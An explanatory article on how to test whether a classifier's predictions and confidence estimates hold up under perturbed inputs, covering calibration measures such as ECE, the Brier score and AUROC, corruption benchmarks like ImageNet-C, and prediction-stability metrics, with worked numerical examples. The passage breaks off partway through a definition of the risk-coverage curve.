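# Testing whether a model's predictions and uncertainty estimates hold up under perturbed inputs

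## What is being tested when a model is given perturbed inputs?

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on new examples of the same kind it learned from. For instance, they might test an image classifier that learned from a million photographs on several thousand others from the same source. These unaltered test inputs are called *clean data*. Inputs in everyday use are messier because lenses go out of focus, fog obscures scenes, people mistype questions, and sensors drift. A perturbation test imitates these problems. The tester takes inputs with known answers, alters them in a way that should not change the correct answer, such as slightly blurring a photograph of a cat, and runs the model again.

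A *perturbation* is any such change to an input. A *corruption* is a perturbation that imitates ordinary damage such as noise, blur or compression, and its *severity* is its strength, usually graded from 1 to 5. *Distribution shift* is the broader term for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

A perturbation test checks whether a model's answers are still right and whether the probabilities attached to them still match its accuracy. A model can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and other parts of a system may act on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network is unsure. If fog makes the network less accurate and its probabilities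 drop to match, the car can react. If the probabilities stay high, the rest of the system gets no warning.

### From raw scores to confidence

A classifier picks one answer from a fixed list of classes. For each input it first computes one raw score per class, a *logit*, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

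The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. Suppose the classes cat, dog and fox have scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, here cat, and its *confidence* is that probability, 67%. *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs the model answers correctly. Confidence can be computed for each prediction without knowing the right answer, but measuring accuracy requires a batch of predictions and their right answers.

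Nothing in the formula ties the 67% to how often such answers are right. The probabilities for cat, dog and fox must add up to 1 for any input, even a picture of a bus or pure static, and one of them could still be 99%. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) warns against reading softmax outputs as certainty, because the raw scores can become large far from the training data, and softmax turns a large lead into a probability of almost 1. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that an image network confidently mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and the other as "stone wall" at 88%.

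### Calibration

Whether a confidence of 80% deserves to be read as 80% is something one has to measure. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence agrees with how often it is right: out of 100 answers given at 80%, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test can check this exactly, because hardly any two predictions share precisely the same confidence. The usual way round is to pool predictions that are close.

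A *reliability diagram* shows how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, for example ten bins each 10 percentage points wide, and plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. If the top bin has an average confidence of 95% but only 80% of its answers are right, its point sits 15 points below the diagonal, and the model is *overconfident* there. A point above the diagonal means *underconfidence*. The diagram also works for language models that state their confidence in words, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses it for two small ones. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large dip may be based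 on only six images.

The *calibration gap* is mean confidence minus accuracy, computed over a bin of predictions or a whole test set. It is positive when the model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. Over a whole test set, overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel out, so a gap of zero doesn't show that the model is calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this cancellation by averaging the absolute gap over the bins.

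A network can be accurate without being well calibrated, or the reverse, as Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) stress in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Guo and colleagues found the opposite problem when they compared a small 5-layer network from the 1990s with a 110-layer one on the same hundred-class image task. The larger network was more accurate but overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, against 4.9% for the older one.

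Although neural networks were generally overconfident for some years, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image networks with heavy pretraining tend to be underconfident on clean data. One of these networks, ConvNeXt, correctly classified 86.2% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes. Its ECE was 9.4%, mostly because its probabilities were too low. Whether a model is over- or underconfident on clean data matters a good deal when the inputs get worse, as the worked example below shows.

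### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin and a word. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and studying the coin further won't help. Someone who speaks no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but, in principle, not aleatoric uncertainty.

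Perturbing an input can make it both more ambiguous and less like the training data. Heavy blur wipes out the strokes that separate a 3 from an 8, so the image contains less evidence of which digit it shows. The blurred image is also unlike anything in a training set of sharp digits. A test score seldom separates these effects.

The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is also less clear than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. A new measurement can separate two classes that overlapped before, so what counts as irreducible depends on what one is allowed to collect. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that accepted definitions can contradict each other. Suppose a learner knows only that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if that means disagreement among the remaining candidates, but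 close to zero if it means how many candidates remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, across many methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which suggests that in practice the estimates mostly measure the same thing.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) warns that a model's uncertainty describes its own predictions and is not guaranteed to match how often they are correct. A test therefore has to compare those predictions with true answers from outside the model.

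### Three ways to get better probabilities

*Temperature scaling* corrects the probabilities after training. It divides every raw score by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z / T)$$

With $T = 2$, the cat in the example above falls from 67% to 51%, and with $T = 0.5$ it rises to 87%. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the true labels on held-out data. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes this method as the most popular way to improve the calibration of classifiers. It cut the ECE of the overconfident 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. But $T$ is a single number fitted on one kind of data, and it applies the same correction to sharp and badly degraded images.

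A *deep ensemble* averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. If the networks agree on a confident prediction, the average stays confident, but if one gives cat 95% and another gives dog 95%, the average spreads the probability across both. The hope is that such disagreement grows as inputs move away from the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default, which requires five training runs.

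*Monte Carlo dropout* is meant to have a similar effect using one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani keep it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times, average the outputs and use their spread as a measure of uncertainty. This takes little compute, but the uncertainty estimates can be unreliable. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted small networks to simple curves with a stretch of data missing. The spread was about as wide inside the gap as outside it, while two Bayesian methods showed the expected widening. These were toy problems, and the researchers call for more evidence before the method is rejected.

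### A worked example

The following results for an image classifier are invented, but the pattern is common. The last two columns show how many errors per 1,000 images we would expect if the classifier's confidence were accurate, and how many occurred.

| Images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap | Errors expected | Errors made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 92% | +2 points | 80 | 100 |
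| Perturbed | 70% | 85% | +15 points | 150 | 300 |

The model's confidence fell on perturbed images, as it should, so it would pass a test that only checked whether confidence drops. But accuracy fell by 20 points and confidence by only 7, so the gap between them grew from 2 points to 15. A user who trusted the probabilities would underestimate the number of errors by a fifth on clean images and would see twice as many errors as expected on perturbed ones.

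Temperature scaling fitted on the clean images would not close this model's 15-point calibration gap on the perturbed images. The gap on the clean images is only 2 points, so the fitted correction is too mild.

Suppose a second model starts out underconfident, with 90% accuracy and 80% confidence on clean images, and goes to 70% and 73% on perturbed ones. Its gap moves from −10 to +3, so a summary that ignored the sign would show better calibration on the perturbed images. Yet the model lost 20 points of accuracy and 7 of confidence, exactly as the first one did. Hekler and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every architecture, which partly offset the underconfidence of the newer ones. Temperature scaling on clean data would make the second model's calibration worse on perturbed images, because it would raise probabilities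 that are already too high there.

### The questions a test should answer

The study that gave the field its standard form is Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They ran a range of methods, including the three above, on image, text and advertising data with increasing amounts of shift, and asked:

- How trustworthy are the uncertainty estimates of different methods once the data have shifted?
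- Does calibration on data like the training data carry over to shifted data?
- How do uncertainty and accuracy vary together under shift, and does any method do well throughout?

They also describe what should ideally happen as the shift grows. Accuracy will fall, and not all of that drop reflects a flaw in the model, but uncertainty should rise with the shift and calibration should stay the same. The first model in the worked example does badly on the first two questions and partly succeeds on the third, because its uncertainty rose, but by too little. In the experiments, uncertainty estimates got worse with shift for every method, and deep ensembles held up best overall.

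Ovadia and colleagues also gave models inputs that belong to none of their classes, such as photographs of house numbers for a model that only sorts animals and vehicles. These inputs have no right answer, so accuracy and calibration are undefined, and one can only check whether confidence drops. This test is related to perturbation but best kept separate from it, because a perturbed input has the same right answer as the original.

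Researchers are still studying these questions. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) trained 420 models and tested them on naturally occurring shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner, partly because findings from artificial corruptions do not always hold for natural shifts. Ensembling was still among the most effective ways to improve calibration.

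A fourth question is whether the model's answers stay the same, a property called *prediction stability*. In *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, a guide for evaluators in the US Department of Defense, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) ask that similar inputs give similar outputs and that performance decline gradually as the perturbation grows. Accuracy alone can miss a failure of stability. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the clean images and 70% of the perturbed ones. It may have kept every answer, or it may have corrected all of its former mistakes and got an equal number of its former successes wrong, which would mean that at least 60% of its answers changed. Stability doesn't prove that a model is good, since one that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable, but evaluators can measure it without knowing the right answers.

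Overfitting, where a model fits accidental patterns in its training data, affects all of these answers. It can raise confidence while accuracy still looks good, and a test set that developers have tuned against no longer represents new data. The answers also vary when a test is repeated. A second test set from the same source, or a second training run with different random choices, will give somewhat different numbers, so a change of a point or two in a gap may be due to chance.

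## Which perturbations should be applied, and how is the stability of predictions measured?

Testers choose perturbations that match the damage they expect in use, because a classifier that copes well with camera noise may still fail in fog. For images, *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) sorts damage by whether it comes from the environment (rain, poor light), the sensor (noise) or rendering (compression). Among the methods for improving robustness in the review, researchers had tested 25 against sensor damage alone, 9 against environmental damage and 7 against rendering damage. They probably focused on sensor damage because noise is the easiest to simulate.

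### The design of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs that many later tests use. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, which already have labels.
2. They chose 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), each with an everyday cause. Gaussian noise appears in poor light, for example, and frost when ice forms on a lens.
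3. They programmed five severities of each type, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Where possible they added random variation, so that each photograph gets its own fog cloud.
4. They kept the original labels, on the assumption that a frog in fog is still a frog.

The set is for testing only, because a network trained on the same corruptions would look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore supply four further types, such as speckle noise and lens spatter, for use during development. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

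### Tabular data and sensor readings

A table of bank customers needs more care than a photograph, because its variables depend on each other. Independent noise could double a customer's bill for May while leaving April and June alone, and such a customer may not exist. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, therefore copy the correlations in the data into the noise. The change to variable $j$ is

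$$\Delta x_j = \epsilon_j \, b \, \sigma_j, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, \hat{P}),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the variable's standard deviation, $\hat{P}$ is the matrix of correlations between the variables, and the *budget* $b$ sets the strength. With a budget of 2% and a standard deviation of 1, 99.7% of the changes lie within ±0.06. Categories such as education have no natural distance between them, so the researchers allow only combinations of categories that occur in the training data.

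They then run $K$ perturbed copies of each row $i$ through the model and measure how far the predictions $\hat{y}_{ik}$ stray from the original prediction $\hat{y}_i$:

$$v_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{y}_{ik} - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

The average of $v_i$ over all rows is the model's volatility. On data about credit card defaults in Taiwan, volatility was higher with correlated noise than with independent noise for all three models tested. For a model made of decision trees, for example, it was 0.521 with correlated noise and 0.456 with independent noise. Many variables in these data, such as successive monthly bills, measure nearly the same thing. Correlated noise pushes these variables in the same direction, while independent noise partly cancels out across them.

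An average over rows doesn't tell a particular customer whether a small error in the form would have changed the decision. An insurer that has turned someone down may need to answer exactly that. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, compute the probability that a plausible error changes a single prediction:

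$$P_{\text{flip}}(x) = \int \mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)] \; p_x(\delta) \, d\delta$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $p_x(\delta)$ describes how likely each error $\delta$ is for this input. The distribution can differ between inputs. For example, a thermometer may be less precise in hot weather. To estimate the probability, one draws $N$ errors from $p_x$, runs the model on each altered input and calculates the share of answers that changed.

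Scher and Trügler applied this to a network that predicts from ten weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport will be below 10 km. Their weather data contain ten alternative estimates for every hour, whose spread shows how uncertain the inputs were and which errors occur together. The flip probability was close to zero for many hours and never exceeded 50%. It ranked the predictions differently from a worst-case test, which measures the smallest input change that flips the answer. The rankings can differ because a nearby flip in one unlikely direction can add less to the flip probability than more distant flips in many directions.

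They limit the method to models with few input variables, because random samples cannot explore a large space. This limit seems too strict for estimating the flip probability. The estimate's sampling error doesn't depend on the number of variables, and 10,000 samples give a standard error of at most half a percentage point. For photographs, the bigger obstacle is $p_x$, because someone has to describe how thousands of pixel values would plausibly change together.

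### Perturbations that remove evidence

All of these perturbations are meant to leave enough evidence in the input to answer the question, so the model's answer should stay the same. Other changes remove evidence. If someone cuts the part of a video where a dog lies down, the true answer to "What did the dog do?" doesn't change, but the model may have no way to find it, in which case its confidence should fall.

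*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tests Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, normally showing it 15 to 18 frames per video. Heavier JPEG compression, which leaves the evidence intact, raised the error rate only from 23.6% to 24.2%. Cutting the video to six frames, which removes evidence, raised it to 27.4%, while the model's median stated confidence stayed at 90%. For example, when asked how a brown dog keeps a white dog down, the model correctly chose "with its paws" at 100% confidence with all the frames, but chose a wrong answer at 70% confidence with six.

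The share of frames removed is a poor measure of lost evidence because videos are repetitive, as Ortiz concedes. With two thirds of the frames removed, accuracy fell by only about 4 points. Mean confidence fell by about 3, from 83.2% to 80.4%, so the calibration gap grew only from about 7 points to 8. Ortiz's conclusion that confidence doesn't track the evidence relies on comparing the small drop in confidence with the share of frames removed.

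Another experiment supports the conclusion better. Ortiz took all six frames from the first half of the video and measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave the five answer letters. Compared with the full set of frames, accuracy fell by 5 points (82.4% to 77.3%) and mean confidence by only 1 point (87.1% to 86.1%). With 300 questions, part of that difference could be chance. A sharper test would use only questions whose answer lies in the second half of the video.

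### When a prediction ought to change

Strong perturbations make it hard to tell a fragile model from a properly sensitive one. If a customer's record changes from no late payments to three, the predicted risk of default should rise, and a model that didn't react would be faulty. Prakash and colleagues therefore keep perturbations small. Even then, high volatility can have a legitimate cause, such as a real threshold in the data. To check for this, they vary one variable at a time and compare the volatile region with a plot of the average prediction against that variable. If the region coincides with a step that makes sense, the model is probably sensitive for good reason. If the prediction goes up and down within a tiny range, the model is more likely unstable.

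A strong corruption can remove the evidence a model needs to classify an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as running from negligible to "pulverizing". *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested street scenes only at severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. Severity can also be checked with people. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduced a newer set of distorted images, measured how hard its distortions are for human observers. When people can no longer recognise the object, a wrong answer from the model is weak evidence of fragility, and its confidence matters more.

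### Measures of stability

The basic measure is accuracy as a function of severity. If $c_s(x)$ is the input $x$ with a corruption of severity $s$, and $s = 0$ means clean, then over $n$ inputs with true answers $y_i$

$$A(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(c_s(x_i)) = y_i].$$

Plotting this against $s$ gives a *robustness curve*. Brown and colleagues recommend such curves and prefer the model that tolerates the larger perturbation before it drops below the required performance, even if it does slightly worse on clean data. The horizontal axis needs a sensible unit, such as the angle for a rotation. Severity grades only rank versions of the same corruption, so fog at severity 3 and blur at severity 3 may not be equally harmful.

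Models start from different clean accuracies, which makes their curves hard to compare. The *relative accuracy loss* expresses the drop as a share of the starting point:

$$R(s) = \frac{A(0) - A(s)}{A(0)}$$

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares image models by relative accuracy, the share of their clean accuracy that they keep on perturbed images. Two of its networks were almost equally accurate on clean photographs, at 80.1% and 80.5%. Under shot noise, the grain caused by the random arrival of light, the first fell to 56.3% and the second to 43.2%, relative losses of 30% and 46%. The second network was trained on computer-generated images, which lack the ordinary flaws of real photographs.

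One model can be more accurate than another on corrupted inputs and still lose more accuracy to the corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, to adjust for some corruptions being harder than others. The newer ResNet-50 averaged 77% of AlexNet's errors on corrupted images. When they first subtracted each network's errors on clean images, the figure was 105%. ResNet-50 therefore did better on corrupted images because it was more accurate on clean ones, even though it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did.

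The *flip rate* measures prediction stability directly:

$$F(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(c_s(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)]$$

With true answers, one can also compute it separately for the inputs the model originally got right, $F_{\text{right}}$, and those it got wrong, $F_{\text{wrong}}$. The three are linked by

$$F = A(0)\,F_{\text{right}} + (1 - A(0))\,F_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and each gets 80 right both before and after the perturbation:

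| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 1 | 12 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 1 | 12 |
| Wrong answers that became a different wrong answer | 0 | 4 |
| Accuracy, clean and perturbed | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |
| Flip rate | 2% | 28% |
| Flip rate of right answers | 1.25% | 15% |
| Flip rate of wrong answers | 5% | 80% |

Their robustness curves would be identical at this severity, yet model B changed more than a quarter of its answers. It flipped 15% of its right answers, and each of those flips is a new error for users. It also flipped 80% of its wrong answers, which is less worrying because they were wrong anyway. Accuracy can never change by more than the flip rate, because every gained or lost point requires a flip.

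Networks often change their predictions even when the input changes only slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. When the change was in scale, an 18-layer network gave different answers to neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. They call this share the "flip probability" and its ratio to AlexNet's the "flip rate". For models that predict a number, Scher and Trügler suggest counting a prediction as changed when it moves by more than a chosen threshold.

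### Do synthetic corruptions predict behaviour under real shifts?

Programmed corruptions are cheap, repeatable and easy to grade, but they are useful mainly if they predict what happens with real inputs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that they mostly don't. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including unaltered photographs from new collections and video frames. To separate robustness from general quality, they defined *effective robustness* as

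$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same $\text{acc}_1$ reach. Robustness to synthetic changes carried over to the natural shifts weakly or not at all. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several shifts, and not every time.

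Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 photographs with real blur, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. However, a network trained on North American shopfronts misclassified 27% of similar pictures but 57% of French ones, and the best of four ways of altering the training images lowered the French error rate only to 55%.

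I think these results are compatible.

The new collections in the first study differ from ImageNet mainly in what they show and how people gathered them, and tests with noise and blur have little bearing on those differences. The blurry photographs, however, contain the damage that synthetic blur imitates.

However, a synthetic corruption doesn't necessarily affect models the way the real condition it's named after does. Agnihotri and colleagues tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores on synthetic corruptions with their scores on real photographs taken in bad conditions. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the correlation was 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between synthetic brightness and real night scenes. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than synthetic fog did. These are correlations between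 raw scores, so some of the agreement may only reflect that some models are better overall, which effective robustness would have filtered out. They also concern how models rank and don't show that synthetic and real conditions lower scores by the same amount. All three studies compare how well models predict, so they don't show whether calibration carries over in the same way.

Synthetic tests also become outdated. *LAION-C* points out that training sets gathered from the web already contain blur and compression damage, so a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity with the corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones. Recent models, including Gemini and GPT-4o, had considerable trouble with the six new distortion types in LAION-C.

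A more realistic option is to perturb the scene or the camera instead of the image file. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a dataset made by photographing existing images on a screen under controlled light and camera settings. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) warns that this procedure may add shifts beyond the intended changes in light and settings. Photographing the same screen under ordinary light with default settings would give a baseline for how much of the performance drop comes from the screen itself.

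## How is it measured whether uncertainty estimates can be trusted?

A perturbation test on a classifier shows how confident the model was in each prediction and whether the prediction was right. The measures below summarize these results in different ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Expected calibration error

ECE uses the bins of a reliability diagram. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

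$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a bin, $\text{acc}$ the share that are right and $\text{conf}$ their mean confidence. Here is an invented set of 1,000 predictions:

| Mean confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 120 | 60% | −5 points | 0.2 × 5 = 1 point |
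| 70% | 200 | 130 | 65% | +5 points | 0.2 × 5 = 1 point |
| 85% | 200 | 150 | 75% | +10 points | 0.2 × 10 = 2 points |
| 95% | 400 | 360 | 90% | +5 points | 0.4 × 5 = 2 points |

The ECE is 6 points, or 0.06. Mean confidence is 80% and accuracy 76%, so the calibration gap is +4 points.

ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. A model with every gap in the table reversed would also get 6 points. ECE can also improve while a model gets worse, as with the second model in the worked example. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which in the table are 5 points and 1 point.

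The result also depends on the bins, because errors inside a bin can cancel out. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have 81% confidence and are right 91% of the time, while the other half have 89% confidence and are right 79% of the time. The confidence is 10 points off for every prediction, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) saw this effect in an ImageNet network in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. The network's calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that.

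ECE normally covers only the probability of the answer the model chose. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis system that puts a benign tumour at 50% and an aggressive cancer at 10%. The patient would want the 10% to be accurate too.

A model that reported 76% confidence for all 1,000 answers in the table would get a perfect ECE, much like the forecaster who always gives the average chance of rain. Ovadia and colleagues note that ECE allows such trivial solutions because it is not a proper scoring rule (explained below).

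### How much of an ECE is due to chance?

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an ECE of zero on a finite test set. Take 1,000 predictions with confidence close to 80%, sorted into 20 bins of 50. If the model is perfectly calibrated, a bin will contain 40 right answers on average, but one may have 37 and another 44. The standard deviation of a bin's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057,$$

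and the average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times that, or 0.045. Since ECE averages absolute deviations, it comes out at about 0.045 when the true calibration error is zero. With 100,000 predictions in the same 20 bins it would be about 0.0045.

This bias is a particular problem in perturbation tests because it changes with accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the bias for a squared version of ECE and shows that it grows as accuracy falls, for models that are right more than half the time. In the example above, chance alone gives an ECE of about 0.025 at 95% accuracy and 0.055 at 60%. If a perturbation cut a model's accuracy from 95% to 60% but left it perfectly calibrated, its measured ECE would still roughly double.

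Using a few wide bins hides errors, while using many narrow ones leaves few predictions in each and adds noise. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) describes this trade-off by splitting the total bias into a part from binning and a part from limited data. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found in simulations that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. They also found less bias when bins held equal numbers of predictions than when they had equal widths, since many networks put most of their predictions into the top bin.

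The choice of estimator can change which correction method is chosen. Roelofs and colleagues tested this with three correction methods on ten image networks. Using the standard ECE led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three networks. Using their own version, which adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, did so for seven.

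Another remedy is to subtract the part of the gap expected from chance. In the example with 50 predictions per bin, a bin's squared gap averages 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032 when the model is perfectly calibrated, so a *debiased* estimator subtracts about that much. Kumar and colleagues proved that this estimator needs far fewer predictions than the uncorrected one when there are many bins, but it works only for squared gaps, not for the absolute gaps in the usual ECE.

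### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. For one input with $K$ classes and predicted probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the Brier score is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Log loss is $-\ln p_{\text{true}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the model gave to the true class. Testers average both over all inputs, and lower is better. The classifier that gave cat 67%, dog 24% and fox 9% gets a Brier score of about 0.06 and a log loss of 0.4 if the animal is a cat, and about 0.34 and 1.4 if it's a dog.

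Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The calculation is short for a single yes-or-no event. If the event happens with probability $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

which is smallest at $p = q$.

Log loss and the Brier score treat very small probabilities differently. If a model gives the true class a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, log loss doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, while the Brier score hardly changes. Ovadia and colleagues see drawbacks in both scores, because a few extreme mistakes can dominate log loss and the Brier score is insensitive to errors about rare events.

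A Brier score combines several properties of a model. To separate them, one can treat each prediction as a forecast that the chosen answer is right, and group predictions with the same confidence. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_m w_m (a_m - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_m w_m (c_m - a_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is overall accuracy and $w_m$, $a_m$ and $c_m$ are the share of predictions, accuracy and confidence in group $m$. *Uncertainty* here measures only how mixed the right and wrong answers are. *Resolution* is large when some groups are much more accurate than others. *Reliability* is the squared calibration error, so despite its name, lower is better.

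If all predictions within each row of the table above share the same confidence, the uncertainty, resolution and reliability terms are 0.1824, 0.0154 and 0.0040, which gives a Brier score of 0.171. The model that always reports 76% has zero resolution and zero reliability error, so its score is 0.182. The original model therefore has a better Brier score but a worse ECE.

The Brier score can rise on perturbed inputs without calibration getting worse. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the uncertainty term alone rises from 0.09 to 0.21. Checking whether calibration changed requires looking at the reliability term separately.

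### Discrimination

People often use confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to check by hand. For this purpose, right answers should tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, but the level of confidence doesn't matter. This property is called *discrimination* and is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one right and one wrong prediction at random and bet that the right one had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) points out that psychologists have long used an equivalent measure to study how well people judge their own answers.

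The 760 right and 240 wrong answers in the table form 182,400 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.69. Now keep the answers but change the confidences, either to 76% for every answer or to 96%, 97%, 98% and 99% for the four rows:

| | Original | Always 76% | Raised to 96–99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| ECE | 6 points | 0 points | 22 points |
| Brier score, right or wrong | 0.171 | 0.182 | 0.227 |
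| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The constant 76% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The raised confidences rank the answers as well as the original confidences do, but a user who believed them would expect 22 errors in 1,000 answers and get 240.

Real models can also improve on one of these properties while getting worse on the other. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) compared methods for correcting confidence, including histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. Histogram binning was the best method overall by ECE but lowered AUROC in most cases, probably because all predictions in a bin get the same confidence and can no longer be ranked by risk.

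The *risk-coverage curve* shows what a model would achieve if it answered only when its confidence $c_i$ reached a threshold $\tau$. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it would answer, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i \, \mathbf{1}[c_i \geq \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \geq \tau]},$$

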